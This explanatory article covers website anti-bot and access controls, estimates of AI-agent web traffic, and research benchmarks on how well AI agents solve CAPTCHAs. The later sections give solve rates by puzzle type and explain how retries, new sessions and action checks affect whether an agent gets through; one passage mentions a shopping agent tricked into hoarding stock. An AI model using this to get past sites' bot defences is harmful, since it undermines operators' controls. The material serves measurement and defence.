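# AI agents and the abuse of anti-bot and access controls

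## How websites try to keep automated visitors out

Many of the visitors to any public website are programs, usually called bots. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) cites industry estimates that 30 to 50 percent of web traffic is automated. Search engines use bots to index pages, companies use them to check that their own sites are still running, and thieves use them to try stolen passwords. Since the 1990s, website operators have built barriers to slow bots down or block them. Many of these barriers rely on tasks that operators assume programs do badly, such as reading a distorted word.

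AI agents make that guess harder. An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, chooses and carries out the steps of a task, for instance by clicking and typing in a browser. A script, the older kind of program, follows fixed instructions. Most of the barriers described below date from when nearly every bot was a script.

### Two different questions

An anti-bot control detects, slows or blocks automated visitors. An access control, such as a login, restricts an account, a page or a function to permitted visitors, and it applies to people and programs alike.

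Whether a visitor is human and whether it is authorized are separate questions. A thief who types in a stolen password by hand is human but has no right to be in the account. An AI agent that logs in at a customer's request to fetch an invoice is a program with the customer's permission, though whether it has the site's permission is a separate question that has reached the courts. A test for whether the visitor is human lets the thief through and may stop the agent, while a password check lets both through. Operators therefore tend to want both controls. W3C's *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2021), a draft note from the web's main standards body, reports that logins alone have not kept malicious visitors out of ticketing, email or social media services.

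### The kinds of barrier

The mildest barrier is a text file called robots.txt, in which an operator lists the parts of a site that crawlers (programs that follow links to collect pages) should not visit. Martijn Koster defined the convention in 1994, and it became a formal internet specification in 2022. That specification, *RFC 9309* by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, states that the rules "are not a form of access authorization" and that anyone who needs to control access should use a measure that does so, such as a password. The file is also public, so listing a path in it reveals that the path exists. Many crawlers follow the rules, but nothing happens to those that don't unless the operator also uses another barrier.

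A rate limit caps how often one visitor can do something, or how often all visitors combined can try to log in to one account. It applies to both people and programs, but people seldom reach it.

Address reputation uses the IP address, the number that identifies where a connection comes from. Operators refuse or distrust addresses with a record of suspicious behaviour. Fayolle and colleagues judge this insufficient on its own because bots change addresses easily. It can also affect legitimate visitors, since an office or a mobile network may put many customers behind one address. Every barrier in this list produces some false positives, which are legitimate visitors whom a site wrongly treats as bots or abusers.

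A CAPTCHA is a challenge that people should find easy and programs hard, such as reading distorted letters, picking photographs from a grid, or dragging a puzzle piece into place. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". W3C repeats an estimate by developers at Cloudflare, a large web security company, that a person needs 32 seconds on average to complete one. A blind person may never complete one that uses distorted letters, because the software that reads pages aloud cannot read the picture. Sound versions exist, but their makers distort the speech as well, to defeat speech recognition.

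Proof-of-work makes every visitor's browser do a small amount of computation, whether the visitor is a person or a bot. The site sends the browser a puzzle that takes many attempts to solve but only one step to check. In a common form, the browser must find an input whose hash (a fixed-length scrambled value) begins with *k* zero bits, which takes about 2<sup>*k*</sup> tries. If that takes half a second, one person will hardly notice, but a crawler that has to solve the puzzle a million times will need nearly six days of processor time. The visitor doesn't have to do anything or hand over personal data. But a bot with enough computing power can still get through, so the makers of one such system recommend it only as a supplement to other checks.

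A risk score is a number that a site computes to estimate how likely a visit is to be automated or abusive. It may draw on the visitor's behaviour and on the browser fingerprint, the set of technical traits that a site can use to recognise a browser or program. The operator then picks a threshold, and a stricter one catches more bots but also inconveniences more customers.

Passwords, second factors and cryptographic keys are access controls, but none of them tests whether a visitor is human. *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, guidance from the US standards agency NIST, describes a password as "something you know" and a phone that receives or generates a one-time code as "something you have". It requires at least 15 characters for a password used alone and at least eight for one used with a second factor. An impostor site can collect a code that a person types in and pass it straight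 on to the real site. Cryptographic keys tied to the real site's name prevent this.

### One login page, both controls

On the login page of an online shop, these barriers operate within seconds of each other. As the page loads, the shop's server looks up the visitor's IP address and counts recent requests from it. Code in the page may also gather signals for a risk score. These checks assess only whether the visitor looks automated. The access control applies once the visitor submits a password.

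Anti-bot controls and access controls can also inform each other. *Introducing reCAPTCHA v3* (Liu, 2018), Google's announcement of a scoring service, suggested that sites ask for a second factor or a phone check when a visitor's score crosses a threshold they set. A customer with the right password and an ordinary score gets straight in, while one with a suspicious score has to provide more proof. The anti-bot control determines how much proof the access control requires, but doesn't refuse anyone itself.

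NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) show why login pages need bot detection. They generally allow at most 100 consecutive failed attempts on one account before the site disables the password or code. With that limit, an attacker guessing a six-digit code has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. But the limit also lets anyone lock the rightful owner out by failing on purpose. To make that harder, NIST suggests requiring a bot-detection challenge before each login attempt, imposing waits that grow from 30 seconds to as much as an hour, and checking whether the visitor's IP address, location, timing and browser fit the usual pattern.

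Limiting login attempts per account does little against credential stuffing. *OAT-008 Credential Stuffing*, an entry in the security foundation OWASP's catalogue of automated threats, defines this as mass login attempts that test stolen pairs of usernames and passwords. The pairs come from a breach at another service, and the attacker hopes that people reuse passwords. The attacker may try each account only once, with the correct password, so anti-bot controls look for the pattern across thousands of accounts that reveals the attack.

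Account takeover means gaining control of another person's account by any method, such as credential stuffing or a fake login page. OWASP lists it as another name for credential stuffing, but keeping the terms separate is useful. Some attackers who find working logins through credential stuffing sell them to other criminals instead of taking over the accounts themselves, according to *What is credential stuffing*, a glossary entry from Akamai, which sells defences against it.

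### From distorted text to hidden scores

*Gotta CAPTCHA 'Em All* (Guerar, Verderame and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea of testing whether a user is human to 1996. In 1997 Andrei Broder and colleagues at a laboratory of the computer maker DEC built a test from distorted text, which the search engine AltaVista used against bots trying to push sites up its rankings. In 2000 Luis von Ahn and Manuel Blum produced a test called Gimpy with Yahoo, which was dealing with chat-room spam and bots that signed up for free accounts. Users had to type at least three of seven distorted words. Accounts differ on who came first, and the W3C note credits Carnegie Mellon University, where von Ahn and Blum worked.

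Von Ahn proposed building each test on a hard problem in artificial intelligence, something most people could do and no program yet could. Such a test works only as long as the problem stays hard. The first version of reCAPTCHA, later a Google product, had its users work on the problem itself. It showed two words from scanned books, one already known and one that text-recognition software had failed to read. Anyone who typed the known word correctly passed, and the system recorded their reading of the other word as a transcription. Later versions used people's answers to label images for machine learning, and W3C wonders whether this created a vicious circle in which the answers helped train programs to defeat later tests.

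By 2014 distorted text no longer worked as a test. Shet (2014), in *Are you a robot?*, reported for Google that AI could read even the hardest variant with 99.8 percent accuracy. Google replaced it with a box labelled "I'm not a robot", but relied less on the click than on an analysis of how the visitor behaved before, during and after it. Visitors got a puzzle only if the analysis was inconclusive. In one week, more than 60 percent of reCAPTCHA traffic on WordPress and more than 80 percent on the game shop Humble Bundle got the box without the puzzle. In 2018 the box became optional too, when Liu announced a version that ran in the background without interrupting visitors and gave the site a score.

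*Dazed & Confused* (2023), a user study of reCAPTCHA, notes that websites still widely used distorted-text tests even though research had shown that they no longer separated people from machines. W3C welcomes hidden scoring checks that ask nothing of disabled users, but objects that some of them expose a good deal of data about the visitor to the company that does the scoring.

Google introduced a new platform on 22 April 2026, the date given in *Google Cloud Fraud Defense*, an overview by its competitor Friendly Captcha. The platform keeps reCAPTCHA as its core bot defence, and Google Cloud describes an added challenge in which the user proves human presence with a QR code. The larger change may be the platform's broader purpose, which heise online's *Instead of picture puzzles* describes as detecting AI agents as well as telling people from classic bots.

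### Scrapers, scripted browsers and AI agents

Fayolle and colleagues sort automated visitors by how they work. A simple scraper requests a page and reads its raw code. It has no browser, so it cannot run the programs embedded in modern pages, and it retrieves little of the content on sites that depend on them. It remains the standard tool for collecting pages in bulk because it costs very little to run.

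A scripted browser is a real browser controlled by fixed instructions, such as opening a page, filling in a field and pressing a button. It is harder to detect because it loads and runs everything a person's browser would. But it handles unexpected situations poorly, so websites use challenges that differ on every visit.

An AI agent often uses the same kind of browser but starts from a goal in ordinary language. The model receives the page, in many cases as an image, and selects the next step. An agent will therefore probably find a checkout button that has moved since yesterday, a change that may stop a script. Some agents also run on the user's own computer, so their visits come from the user's IP address.

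The industry term "AI bot" often blurs these kinds together. It can cover both the crawlers that AI companies use to collect training text and the programs that fetch a page when someone asks a chatbot about it. Both are commonly simple scrapers run for an AI company, with no model controlling the visit. A site owner may well want to block the training crawler but admit a customer's agent.

Abuse "with AI" is a similarly ambiguous phrase, since it can refer to an AI-written script or an AI-operated browser. In the first case, a person asks a model to write a script and then runs it. The script is as fast and as brittle as one written by a programmer, but the AI changes who can produce it. In the second case, the model operates the browser itself, deciding what to do at each step. This changes what the visitor can do when it meets something unexpected, but each step requires another run of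 the model. An experiment on whether agents can solve CAPTCHAs is therefore little evidence of whether chatbots help beginners write attack tools, and vice versa. An agent can also write and run a script midway through a task, in which case the classification depends on whether the script or the model was interacting with the site.

### Why "bot" does not mean "abuser"

A program that checks the price of a washing machine at ten shops every morning is scraping, which means collecting content from websites automatically. OWASP's *OAT-011 Scraping* places scraping in the same catalogue of threats as credential stuffing, but its examples include comparison shopping and bargain hunting. Whether the price checker harms anyone depends on details that the term "scraping" doesn't cover: how much load it puts on the shops' servers, how the data is used, and whether it uses fake accounts.

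A blind customer might use an aid that works alongside a screen reader, the software that reads a page aloud, and presses buttons or fills in forms on request. Its clicks may look mechanical because a program makes them. Mistaking this customer for a bot does more damage than the usual false positive, because blind people are already the group that CAPTCHAs shut out most often.

Credential stuffing is abuse at any speed and with any tool, even if people type in the logins by hand.

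Shopping agents are hard to classify because the same software can make legitimate purchases or abusive ones. Akamai contrasts an agent that finds a product, logs in and pays for it with one that somebody has tricked into buying up stock during a sale through a series of different accounts. The company argues that sorting bots into "good" and "bad" is no longer enough and that sites must judge intent. Akamai sells products for doing this, but the problem is real because thousands of people may use the same agent. A site that can identify the agent but not the person behind it cannot block one hoarder without blocking everyone else who uses it.

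## How much web traffic comes from AI agents

Several companies reported in 2026 that bots now make more web requests than people do. Only a small part of this traffic comes from AI agents. In the available counts, agents that click and type made well under 1 percent of visits in late 2026. Their number was rising quickly, however, and the counts miss agents that pass for people.

### Bots of every kind

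The most widely quoted figures come from Thales, a French technology group that sells bot defences. Chang (2026), in *Bad Bots in the Agentic Age*, reports for the company that bots generated 53 percent of internet traffic in 2025 and "bad bots" 40 percent, both as shares of all traffic. The press release from Thales (2026) was less clear, giving bots "over half of all traffic, with 40% classified as malicious". The engineering institution IET took this to mean 40 percent of the bots, which would be only 21 percent of traffic, and also described the bots in general as AI-driven. Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic* confirms that the 40 percent is a share of all traffic, with benign bots making up another 13 percent and people the remaining 47 percent.

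Other measurements range from about a quarter of traffic to well over half. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes a high figure from Cloudflare, while *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (TechnologyChecker, 2026) takes a much lower one from Cloudflare's public data. *Nearly two-thirds of tested websites fail every bot test* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the share that DataDome, a bot-defence firm, found in trillions of requests to more than 75,000 customer sites. *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)* (Packer, 2026) uses the smallest sample, 9.8 million visitors counted for Telltale Bot, a two-month-old detection service with a few dozen customers.

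| Network | Reported by | What it counted | Bots' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thales | Chang | All traffic it observed, 2025 | 53% |
| Cloudflare | Osmonbekov | Requests for web pages, June 2026 | 57.5% |
| Cloudflare | TechnologyChecker | All web requests, July to September 2026 | 35.5% |
| DataDome | Pogorelec | All requests, July 2025 to June 2026 | 26.5% |
| Telltale Bot | Packer | Visitors whose browsers run code in the page, 30 days to late November 2026 | 44% |

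The two Cloudflare figures differ mainly because one counts only requests for pages and the other counts all requests. A person's browser requests a page and then the many images and other files that belong to it, while a simple scraper may request only the page, so bots make up a larger share of page requests than of all requests. Neither figure counts visitors, and one visitor can make many requests. For example, an engineer in IBM's *The web's top user?* points out that one question to a research assistant can set off around 20 searches.

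The samples are also skewed. Packer notes that site owners are more likely to sign up for his service or Cloudflare's if they think they have a bot problem, so the true share is probably somewhat lower. A PitchBook analyst told Osmonbekov that there is no standard way to measure bot traffic, because no provider sees the whole web.

Most bot traffic has nothing to do with AI. PPC Land, citing Cloudflare's figures for 2025, reports that people made 43.5 percent of requests for web pages and non-AI bots made 47.9 percent. AI bots made only 4.2 percent, according to Cloudflare (2025). That figure excludes Google's main crawler, which made another 4.5 percent and collects pages for both search and AI training. *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* (Benjamin, 2026) reports a much higher share, using figures from the data company 51Degrees. Some of the difference may be due to growth,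 and some to whether Google's crawler is counted as an AI bot.

Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026) announces that "agent traffic" has crossed a historic threshold, but its figure of over 50 percent covers all non-human traffic, not just AI agents.

### Crawlers, page fetchers and agents

HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) divides AI traffic into training crawlers, agents and "AI scrapers", which fetch specific, current information, often to answer a question somebody has just asked a chatbot. The company, another seller of bot defences, analysed more than a quadrillion interactions with its customers' sites and apps in 2025.

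In January 2025, training crawlers made up roughly 90 percent of this AI traffic and scrapers the other 10 percent. By December, the split was 74 percent crawlers, 24 percent scrapers and 1.7 percent agents. Over the whole year, crawlers made up 67.5 percent and scrapers 31.9 percent, which leaves about 0.6 percent for agents. That fits HUMAN Security's figures for individual products, which give Perplexity's Comet browser 0.4 percent and OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent 0.2 percent. The company's *The CISO's Guide to AI and Agentic Traffic* (2026) lists the December figure for agents beside the full-year figures for crawlers and scrapers, so its column adds up to 101.1 percent.

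These numbers don't cleanly separate crawlers from scrapers. ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages at a ChatGPT user's request, made up 31.8 percent of AI traffic, almost the entire scraper share. OpenAI's search crawler made up another 19.5 percent, too much to fit in the rest of that share, so HUMAN apparently counted it as a training crawler even though it gathers pages for search.

Cloudflare separates these uses in its figures for July to September 2026, which TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) collected. The figures cover only verified bots, meaning those whose identity Cloudflare has confirmed. AI crawlers made 22.1 percent of those bots' requests, AI search 7.0 percent and AI assistants 3.4 percent, so about a tenth of this AI traffic came from assistants fetching pages for users. An agent working through an ordinary browser would generally not appear in these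 figures.

DataDome's terminology is the most likely to mislead, because it applies "AI agent" to programs that don't click and type. DataDome (2026) announced that "AI agent traffic" had risen 45 percent in a quarter, to 17.7 billion requests between April and June. Most of those requests came from two such programs, both Meta's. DataDome's *The AI Traffic Report* (2026) describes one as collecting training data and the other as indexing pages for AI search.

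DataDome counts agentic browsers (browsers that an AI agent can operate) as a separate category. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* that they made 58.2 million requests in September 2026. DataDome recorded nearly 25 billion AI requests that quarter, an average of about 8.3 billion a month, so agentic browsers made roughly 0.7 percent of an average month's AI requests.

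### What growth of 7,851 percent means

HUMAN's best-known finding is that traffic from agents grew 7,851 percent between 2024 and 2025, to 79.5 times its earlier level. HUMAN doesn't publish agents' starting share of traffic, but it does say that they grew from "a very low base". If agents made 0.01 percent of all requests in 2024 and total traffic stayed the same, their share a year later would be about 0.8 percent. If they started from 0.001 percent, it would be only 0.08 percent.

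Osmonbekov compares this with growth of 597 percent for scrapers "over the same stretch", but the periods differ. The scraper figure is growth from January to December 2025, while the agent figure is growth from one year to the next, and several of the main agent products came out during the second year.

HUMAN has given conflicting figures for agents' share of web traffic. In MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster* (2026), a HUMAN representative says that agents produced about 2 percent of the online traffic the company observed. But the company's report puts agents at 1.7 percent of AI traffic in December, and AI traffic is only part of the total. The representative probably meant 2 percent of AI traffic, which would make agents' share of all traffic much smaller than 2 percent.

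Growth in agent traffic was uneven in the first eight months of 2026. HUMAN Security's monthly figures show a 4.3 percent fall in May, according to PPC Land (2026). HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026) reports a 14.8 percent rise in June and a decline in July, and its edition for August reports a 27 percent rise to a new high.

On 8 September Meta launched Muse, a personal agent with its own browser. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reports that HUMAN saw eight times as much agent traffic in October as in August, and that Muse sent 59 percent of October's agent requests. A share measured in 2025 is therefore of little use for estimating the share in late 2026.

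One company's figures are also hard to check against another's. HUMAN had earlier put Muse at 72 percent of daily agent requests, averaged over a period it didn't specify. DataDome put it at 33 percent for September, but had detected Muse only on the last nine days of the month.

In the most recent estimate, Packer found that agents made up 0.2 percent of the visitors he counted in the 30 days to 28 November 2026, or 0.35 percent excluding other bots. The sample is small, but Packer sells agent detection and would presumably have preferred a higher figure.

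### Agents that the counts miss

Bot-defence firms can count only the agents they recognise. HUMAN identifies the companies behind AI traffic from the name a program gives and the infrastructure it uses, but acknowledges that those names are unreliable. Help Net Security notes that the Thales figures cover only AI programs that declare themselves or that Thales can detect. Chang adds that attackers can run their own language models, which don't identify themselves.

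An agent in an ordinary browser on its user's own computer is especially easy to miss. The site may record it as a person, or as a traditional bot if its behaviour looks mechanical. Arkose Labs, another bot-defence firm, found that 97.7 percent of legitimate agent sessions carried no verified identity (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says*). Sites can also mistake other bots for AI agents, because some scripts falsely give the name of a well-known AI bot.

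Nobody knows how large the undercount is. If Packer's service missed nine agents for every one it found, agents would actually make up about 2 percent of visitors. That would matter a great deal to an online shop, but it would still be far below the share for all bots.

Figures from organisations that don't sell bot defences are scarce. OECD's *AI-Driven Bot Attacks Surge 12.5x, Dominate Internet Traffic in 2025* (2026) adds no independent figures because it only summarises the Thales report. The best outside check comes from Microsoft Clarity, an analytics tool that shows site owners how visitors use their pages. Packer reports on a Clarity study of 5.2 million agent sessions across 230,511 projects, which is about 23 sessions per project and less than one a day.

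Clarity didn't publish the total number of sessions, so Packer estimated the agents' share using two guesses about the average site's traffic. At 50,000 sessions a month, agents made about 0.05 percent of them, and at 10,000, about 0.25 percent. The data covered only agents from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and ended on 9 September, a day after Muse's launch. Even so, the estimates are of the same order of magnitude as Packer's own result, and the data come from a company with a different reason for counting.

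Clarity also found that 25 percent of agent sessions reached a checkout, whereas HUMAN's October figure is 1.9 percent. These may not conflict, since Clarity counted sessions and HUMAN counted requests. If an agent opens 30 product pages and then one checkout page, its session reached checkout, but only one of its 31 requests did.

### What the volume says about harm

These totals don't measure how much damage agents do. Thales reports that the AI-driven attacks it blocked rose from 2 million to 25 million a day during 2025. Over the year it blocked 17.2 trillion malicious bot requests, or about 47 billion a day, so even at the higher rate, it could link about one in 1,900 to AI. The true proportion could be much higher, since attackers have good reason to hide their use of AI.

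HUMAN reports that benign and malicious automation differ by only half a percentage point in their share of all the interactions it analysed. It doesn't give either share or say which is larger.

Good and bad bots may well be hard to tell apart, but their almost equal shares of traffic aren't evidence of it. In its guide for security chiefs, HUMAN nevertheless uses the small gap to argue that the margin between helpful and harmful automation is "razor-thin". The near-equality may also depend on HUMAN's definitions, since Thales found three times as much malicious automation as benign.

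DataDome's *State of Bot & Agent Security Report, 2026* (2026) reports that monthly AI requests to login pages on its customers' sites grew more than eightfold, from 11.9 million in January 2026 to 99.7 million in June. DataDome says that some of these requests may come from agents acting for their users. Login pages, forms, carts, payment pages and account-creation pages together received 605.6 million AI requests in the first half of the year, about 2 percent of the AI requests DataDome recorded.

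Most of the June requests to login pages probably didn't come from agentic browsers. DataDome counted only 12.5 million requests from those browsers in August, across all types of pages. For them to have sent most of the June login requests, their traffic would have to have fallen sharply over the summer, and HUMAN's monthly data show no such drop. The requests may instead have come from crawlers following links to login pages or from scripts using false AI names.

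Pogorelec reports that credential stuffing was flat over the year in DataDome's data, with sharp drops and recoveries, so it did not show a matching rise either.

DataDome recorded a 124 percent increase in total malicious bot traffic between July 2025 and June 2026, while human traffic grew 13.2 percent and AI traffic 82.3 percent. Scraping made up 70.9 percent of the malicious traffic. DataDome suggests that companies collecting data for AI products may be behind some of the growth, but that is a guess about who wants the data and isn't evidence that agents collected it.

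Whether a bot is labeled "malicious" also depends partly on what site owners choose to allow. Thales found that more than 10 percent of sessions by AI page fetchers triggered its rules for bad bots. Help Net Security notes that many of the blocks resulted from customers' own policies on which AI tools to admit.

The number of attacks can also fall while attackers become more persistent. HUMAN recorded over 30 percent fewer attempted account takeovers in 2025 than in 2024, but attempts to take over accounts after login more than quadrupled, to an average of 402,000 per customer. HUMAN says better protection of login pages may have pushed attackers towards methods that take more skill and manual work.

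## How well AI agents solve CAPTCHAs

An agent may have to solve a puzzle before it can sign up, log in or buy anything on a website. Several research groups have tested agents on these puzzles, mostly with visual CAPTCHAs. In a benchmark from May 2025, people solved 93 percent of the puzzles and the best agent solved 40 percent. In a different benchmark from June 2026, the best agent solved 90 percent. When the later benchmark also checked how agents moved and clicked, every agent solved less than half.

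### What a visual puzzle demands

In one common puzzle, the visitor sees a cluttered picture and a row of small icons, and must click the same icons in the picture in the order given. This requires recognising each icon, finding it, clicking on it and keeping track of which one comes next. A model that does one of these things well may do another badly.

Models are best at recognition. The benchmark *HLL* ("Humanity's Last Line of Verification"; Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models. Four of them read distorted text correctly every time but solved only 22 to 56 percent of the puzzles that required selecting icons in order.

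Locating a target is harder because the puzzle accepts a click only within a fixed margin. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, worked out that a dot belonged at the end of a path but repeatedly clicked near the centre instead. *COGNITION* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a related error. When models were asked to explain their answers, some explanations described the right region or way of counting, but the coordinates or total that followed didn't match.

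Puzzles with several steps also require the agent to remember what it has already done. Song and colleagues saw agents lose track of which targets they had selected, submit too early, or repeat a move that had just failed.

Luo and colleagues asked people to count the steps in each puzzle, and the average was 2.94. For an ordered-icon puzzle, a person counted three steps and o3 counted five, because the model listed memorising the order and checking the page as separate steps. Luo and colleagues interpret this as overthinking, but the person and the model were only describing the task, so they may have counted differently.

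### The first measurements of agents

The Open CaptchaWorld benchmark contains 225 puzzles of 20 types, which agents attempt in a real browser. Luo and colleagues left out distorted text and simple image sorting because ordinary software could already solve them. The best agent used o3 and scored 40.0 percent, compared with 93.3 percent for people. Agents using GPT-4.1 (April 2025) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) scored 25 percent, and one using Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) scored 20 percent.

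These scores are imprecise because each agent saw each puzzle type only once. Eight successes out of 20 are compatible with a true solve rate of about 20 to 60 percent. The paper's breakdown by type also lists only seven successes for o3, which would be 35 percent.

In *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?*, Teoh, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested Halligan, a research system, on a much larger sample of 2,600 challenges from 26 types of visual CAPTCHA. Halligan solved 60.7 percent of them. Over 30 days, it also solved 70.6 percent of new challenges from CAPTCHAs in real use.

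Halligan ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Luo and colleagues tested GPT-4o in a general-purpose agent, which solved 5.7 percent of their puzzles. The two tests used different puzzles, which probably explains part of the gap, but Halligan also combined the model with software built for solving CAPTCHAs. A general agent's low score is therefore weak evidence that the puzzles can't be solved with the same model.

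According to the project page for *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?*, 280 of Halligan's 1,023 wrong answers were nearly right, for example with one wrong character, a slider a few pixels off, or a count off by one. If those 280 had passed, the solve rate would have been 71 percent. Fewer than 4 percent of the failures came from misunderstanding the instructions.

Halligan was also about as fast as people, so a time limit strict enough to stop it would have stopped many people too. It took a median of 4.5 seconds to work out a solution and 6.3 seconds to carry it out, while human solving times ranged from 3.1 to 42 seconds.

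### Special training and stored images

Attackers can also train a model for one kind of puzzle. In *MCA-Bench*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2025) trained a separate version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small 2025 model that anyone can download, for each of 20 puzzle types. They tested these versions on 4,000 puzzles. Averaged over the 20 types, the versions solved 64 percent at the first attempt and people solved 86 percent.

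Results varied widely by CAPTCHA type. The trained versions did better than people on seven of the 20 types, including distorted words, where they scored 98.5 percent and people scored 84 percent. Before training, the same model had solved 2 percent of the distorted words, even with two attempts. Training barely helped with a jigsaw in which the visitor swaps tiles to restore a picture. The trained version solved 1.5 percent of those, compared with 80.5 percent for people.

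In December 2025, Wang and colleagues tested general models on 18 puzzle types from the Open CaptchaWorld collection. The newest model was GPT-5.1 (November 2025), and the others included GPT-5 (August 2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) and two versions of Gemini 2.5. The models received the puzzles as stored images and gave typed answers instead of operating a browser.

The seven models averaged 42.3 percent with the original instructions. Rewriting the instructions for each CAPTCHA type raised the average by only about one point. GPT-5 did best, reaching 60.7 percent with the rewritten instructions, which is coincidentally the same as Halligan's score.

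Average success rates stayed below 20 percent on six CAPTCHA types, including counting dice, clicking objects in order and placing a dot. On another of the six, rotating an object to match a reference, GPT-5's success rate rose from zero to 50 percent in a follow-up experiment, which suggests that a puzzle can become easier for agents without the release of a new model.

### Models from 2026

HLL is the most recent of the large benchmarks. Song and colleagues built a simulator with ten types of puzzle and tested models available by the spring of 2026. Some runs placed the puzzle in a realistic web page with distracting content, and others used a harder version of the puzzle. In the strictest runs, the simulator accepted a correct answer only if the agent's recorded actions supported it. For instance, an agent that dragged a piece into place had to move it continuously.

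| Condition | Puzzle types | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean page | 10 | 90.0% | 73.8% | 70.0% |
| Page with distractions | 10 | 79.2% | 65.8% | 70.4% |
| Harder puzzles | 5 | 62.0% | 24.0% | 37.0% |
| Actions checked as well | 8 | 23.8% | 45.0% | 26.3% |

The five other models scored between 9 and 58 percent on clean pages.

Claude Opus 4.6 lost the most when the simulator checked actions. Without the check, it solved 88.0 percent of CAPTCHAs of the same eight types. With the check, its score on one type, restoring a scrambled picture, fell from 96.5 percent to zero. This drop may be due as much to the software that carries out an agent's clicks and drags as to the model, so better software alone might raise the score. Song and colleagues didn't test people, so nobody knows how many legitimate visitors the same checks would reject.

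HLL gave agents up to 20 minutes per puzzle, but a real puzzle may expire much sooner. One of the strongest models of 2026 ran out of time in this way. Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, relays an account of a transcript that Anthropic published in September. An agent had to pick the shape that didn't match the others, and it kept going over the same images and doubting its conclusions until the challenge expired. Slashdot's *Anthropic Reveals Rogue AI Agents Hate CAPTCHAs* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, identifies the model as Mythos 5, to which Anthropic restricted access. Semafor also covered the case in *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026).

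The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 reported in *GPT-6击穿48道地狱级验证码，最聪明的AI，遇上最笨的人类* (2026) that GPT-6 cleared all 48 levels of "I'm Not a Robot", a browser game by Neal Agarwal that parodies CAPTCHAs. The levels include drawing a perfect circle and parking a car, which require precise control that earlier models lacked.

Neither case gives a solve rate. The Anthropic transcript shows one failed attempt, and the game isn't a check that websites use. Together they suggest that the best models of late 2026 can solve very difficult puzzles but still sometimes get stuck on easy ones.

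### Why the scores don't line up

Models have become better at solving CAPTCHAs. Benchmark scores rose from 40 percent to 90 percent in a year, but the tests differ too much to tell how much of that rise is due to better models.

| Benchmark | Model behind the best result | How it took the test | People | Best average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | o3 (April 2025) | General agent in a browser, one puzzle per type | 93.3% | 40.0% |
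| Teoh and colleagues | GPT-4o (2024) | Purpose-built system, interactive puzzles | – | 60.7% |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) | Separate training for each type | 86% | 64% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-5 (August 2025) | Typed answers to stored images | – | 60.7% |
| Song and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 (by spring 2026) | General agent in a simulator, clean page | – | 90.0% |

Scores depend on which puzzles are tested. Luo and colleagues excluded distorted text as too easy, but Song and colleagues included it, and several models got full marks on it. Removing distorted text from Song and colleagues' test would lower the average to 88.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 70.0 to 66.7 percent for GPT-5.4.

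Stored images and live pages test different abilities. A model answering from a stored image only has to state a number or a position, while an agent on a live page has to carry out the action and notice what changed. Working on a live page can make a puzzle harder or easier. Finding a path was one of the easier tasks from stored images, but o3 failed it in the browser. GPT-5 couldn't solve the rotation puzzle from stored images at first, but o3 solved it in the browser, perhaps because it could turn the object and look again. With so few puzzles per type, chance could also explain both results.

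Human accuracy also varies. People scored 93.3 percent in Open CaptchaWorld but only 72 to 76 percent on their first attempt at the sliding and rotating puzzles in MCA-Bench. 爱范儿 cites 2023 research in which, on the CAPTCHA types with comparable data, people were 50 to 85 percent accurate and bots were 85 to 100 percent accurate. Bots were therefore already more accurate than people on some CAPTCHAs before AI agents were common.

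### Why 40 percent can be enough

A bot can fail most puzzles and still get through if the site lets it try again. Wang and colleagues assume that each attempt succeeds independently with the same probability *p*, so the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

A bot that solves a CAPTCHA 40 percent of the time has about a 22 percent chance of failing three times in a row (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). If a site allows three attempts, the bot therefore gets through 78 percent of the time, and it makes just under two attempts on average. With ten attempts, it would get through more than 99 percent of the time. Even a bot that solves only one puzzle in ten would succeed 27 percent of the time with three attempts and 65 percent of the time with ten.

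This is why sites limit retries. Wang and colleagues call a type of puzzle broken if its solve rate is above 40 percent, and 11 of their 18 types were above that threshold.

A limit of one attempt would be stricter still, but it would block many people. In MCA-Bench, 26 percent of people failed the sliding-block puzzle on the first attempt, but only 2 percent failed twice.

Retrying helped the models in that benchmark very little. The trained version solved 36 percent of the sliding-block puzzles at the first attempt and 36.5 percent within five attempts, while the formula predicts 89 percent within five. The most likely explanation is that the model faced the same puzzle each time and kept making the same mistake. Wang and colleagues assume that the site supplies a new puzzle after each failure, as websites typically do, and they checked the formula on some of their tasks. The 78 percent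 figure is therefore reasonable for a site that changes the puzzle, but probably too high for one that repeats it.

Retry limits also depend on the site recognising a returning visitor. A per-session limit does little to stop a bot that can start a new session from another IP address.

The o3 run in Open CaptchaWorld cost $66.40, or about $8 per solved puzzle. By the end of 2025, Wang and colleagues estimated that each success cost less than 10 cents on the easier types and ten to a hundred times more on the six hard ones. Citing older research, they said human solving services charge 0.5 to 2 cents per puzzle. An attacker who only wanted cheap solutions may still have had little reason to switch from these services to a general AI model.

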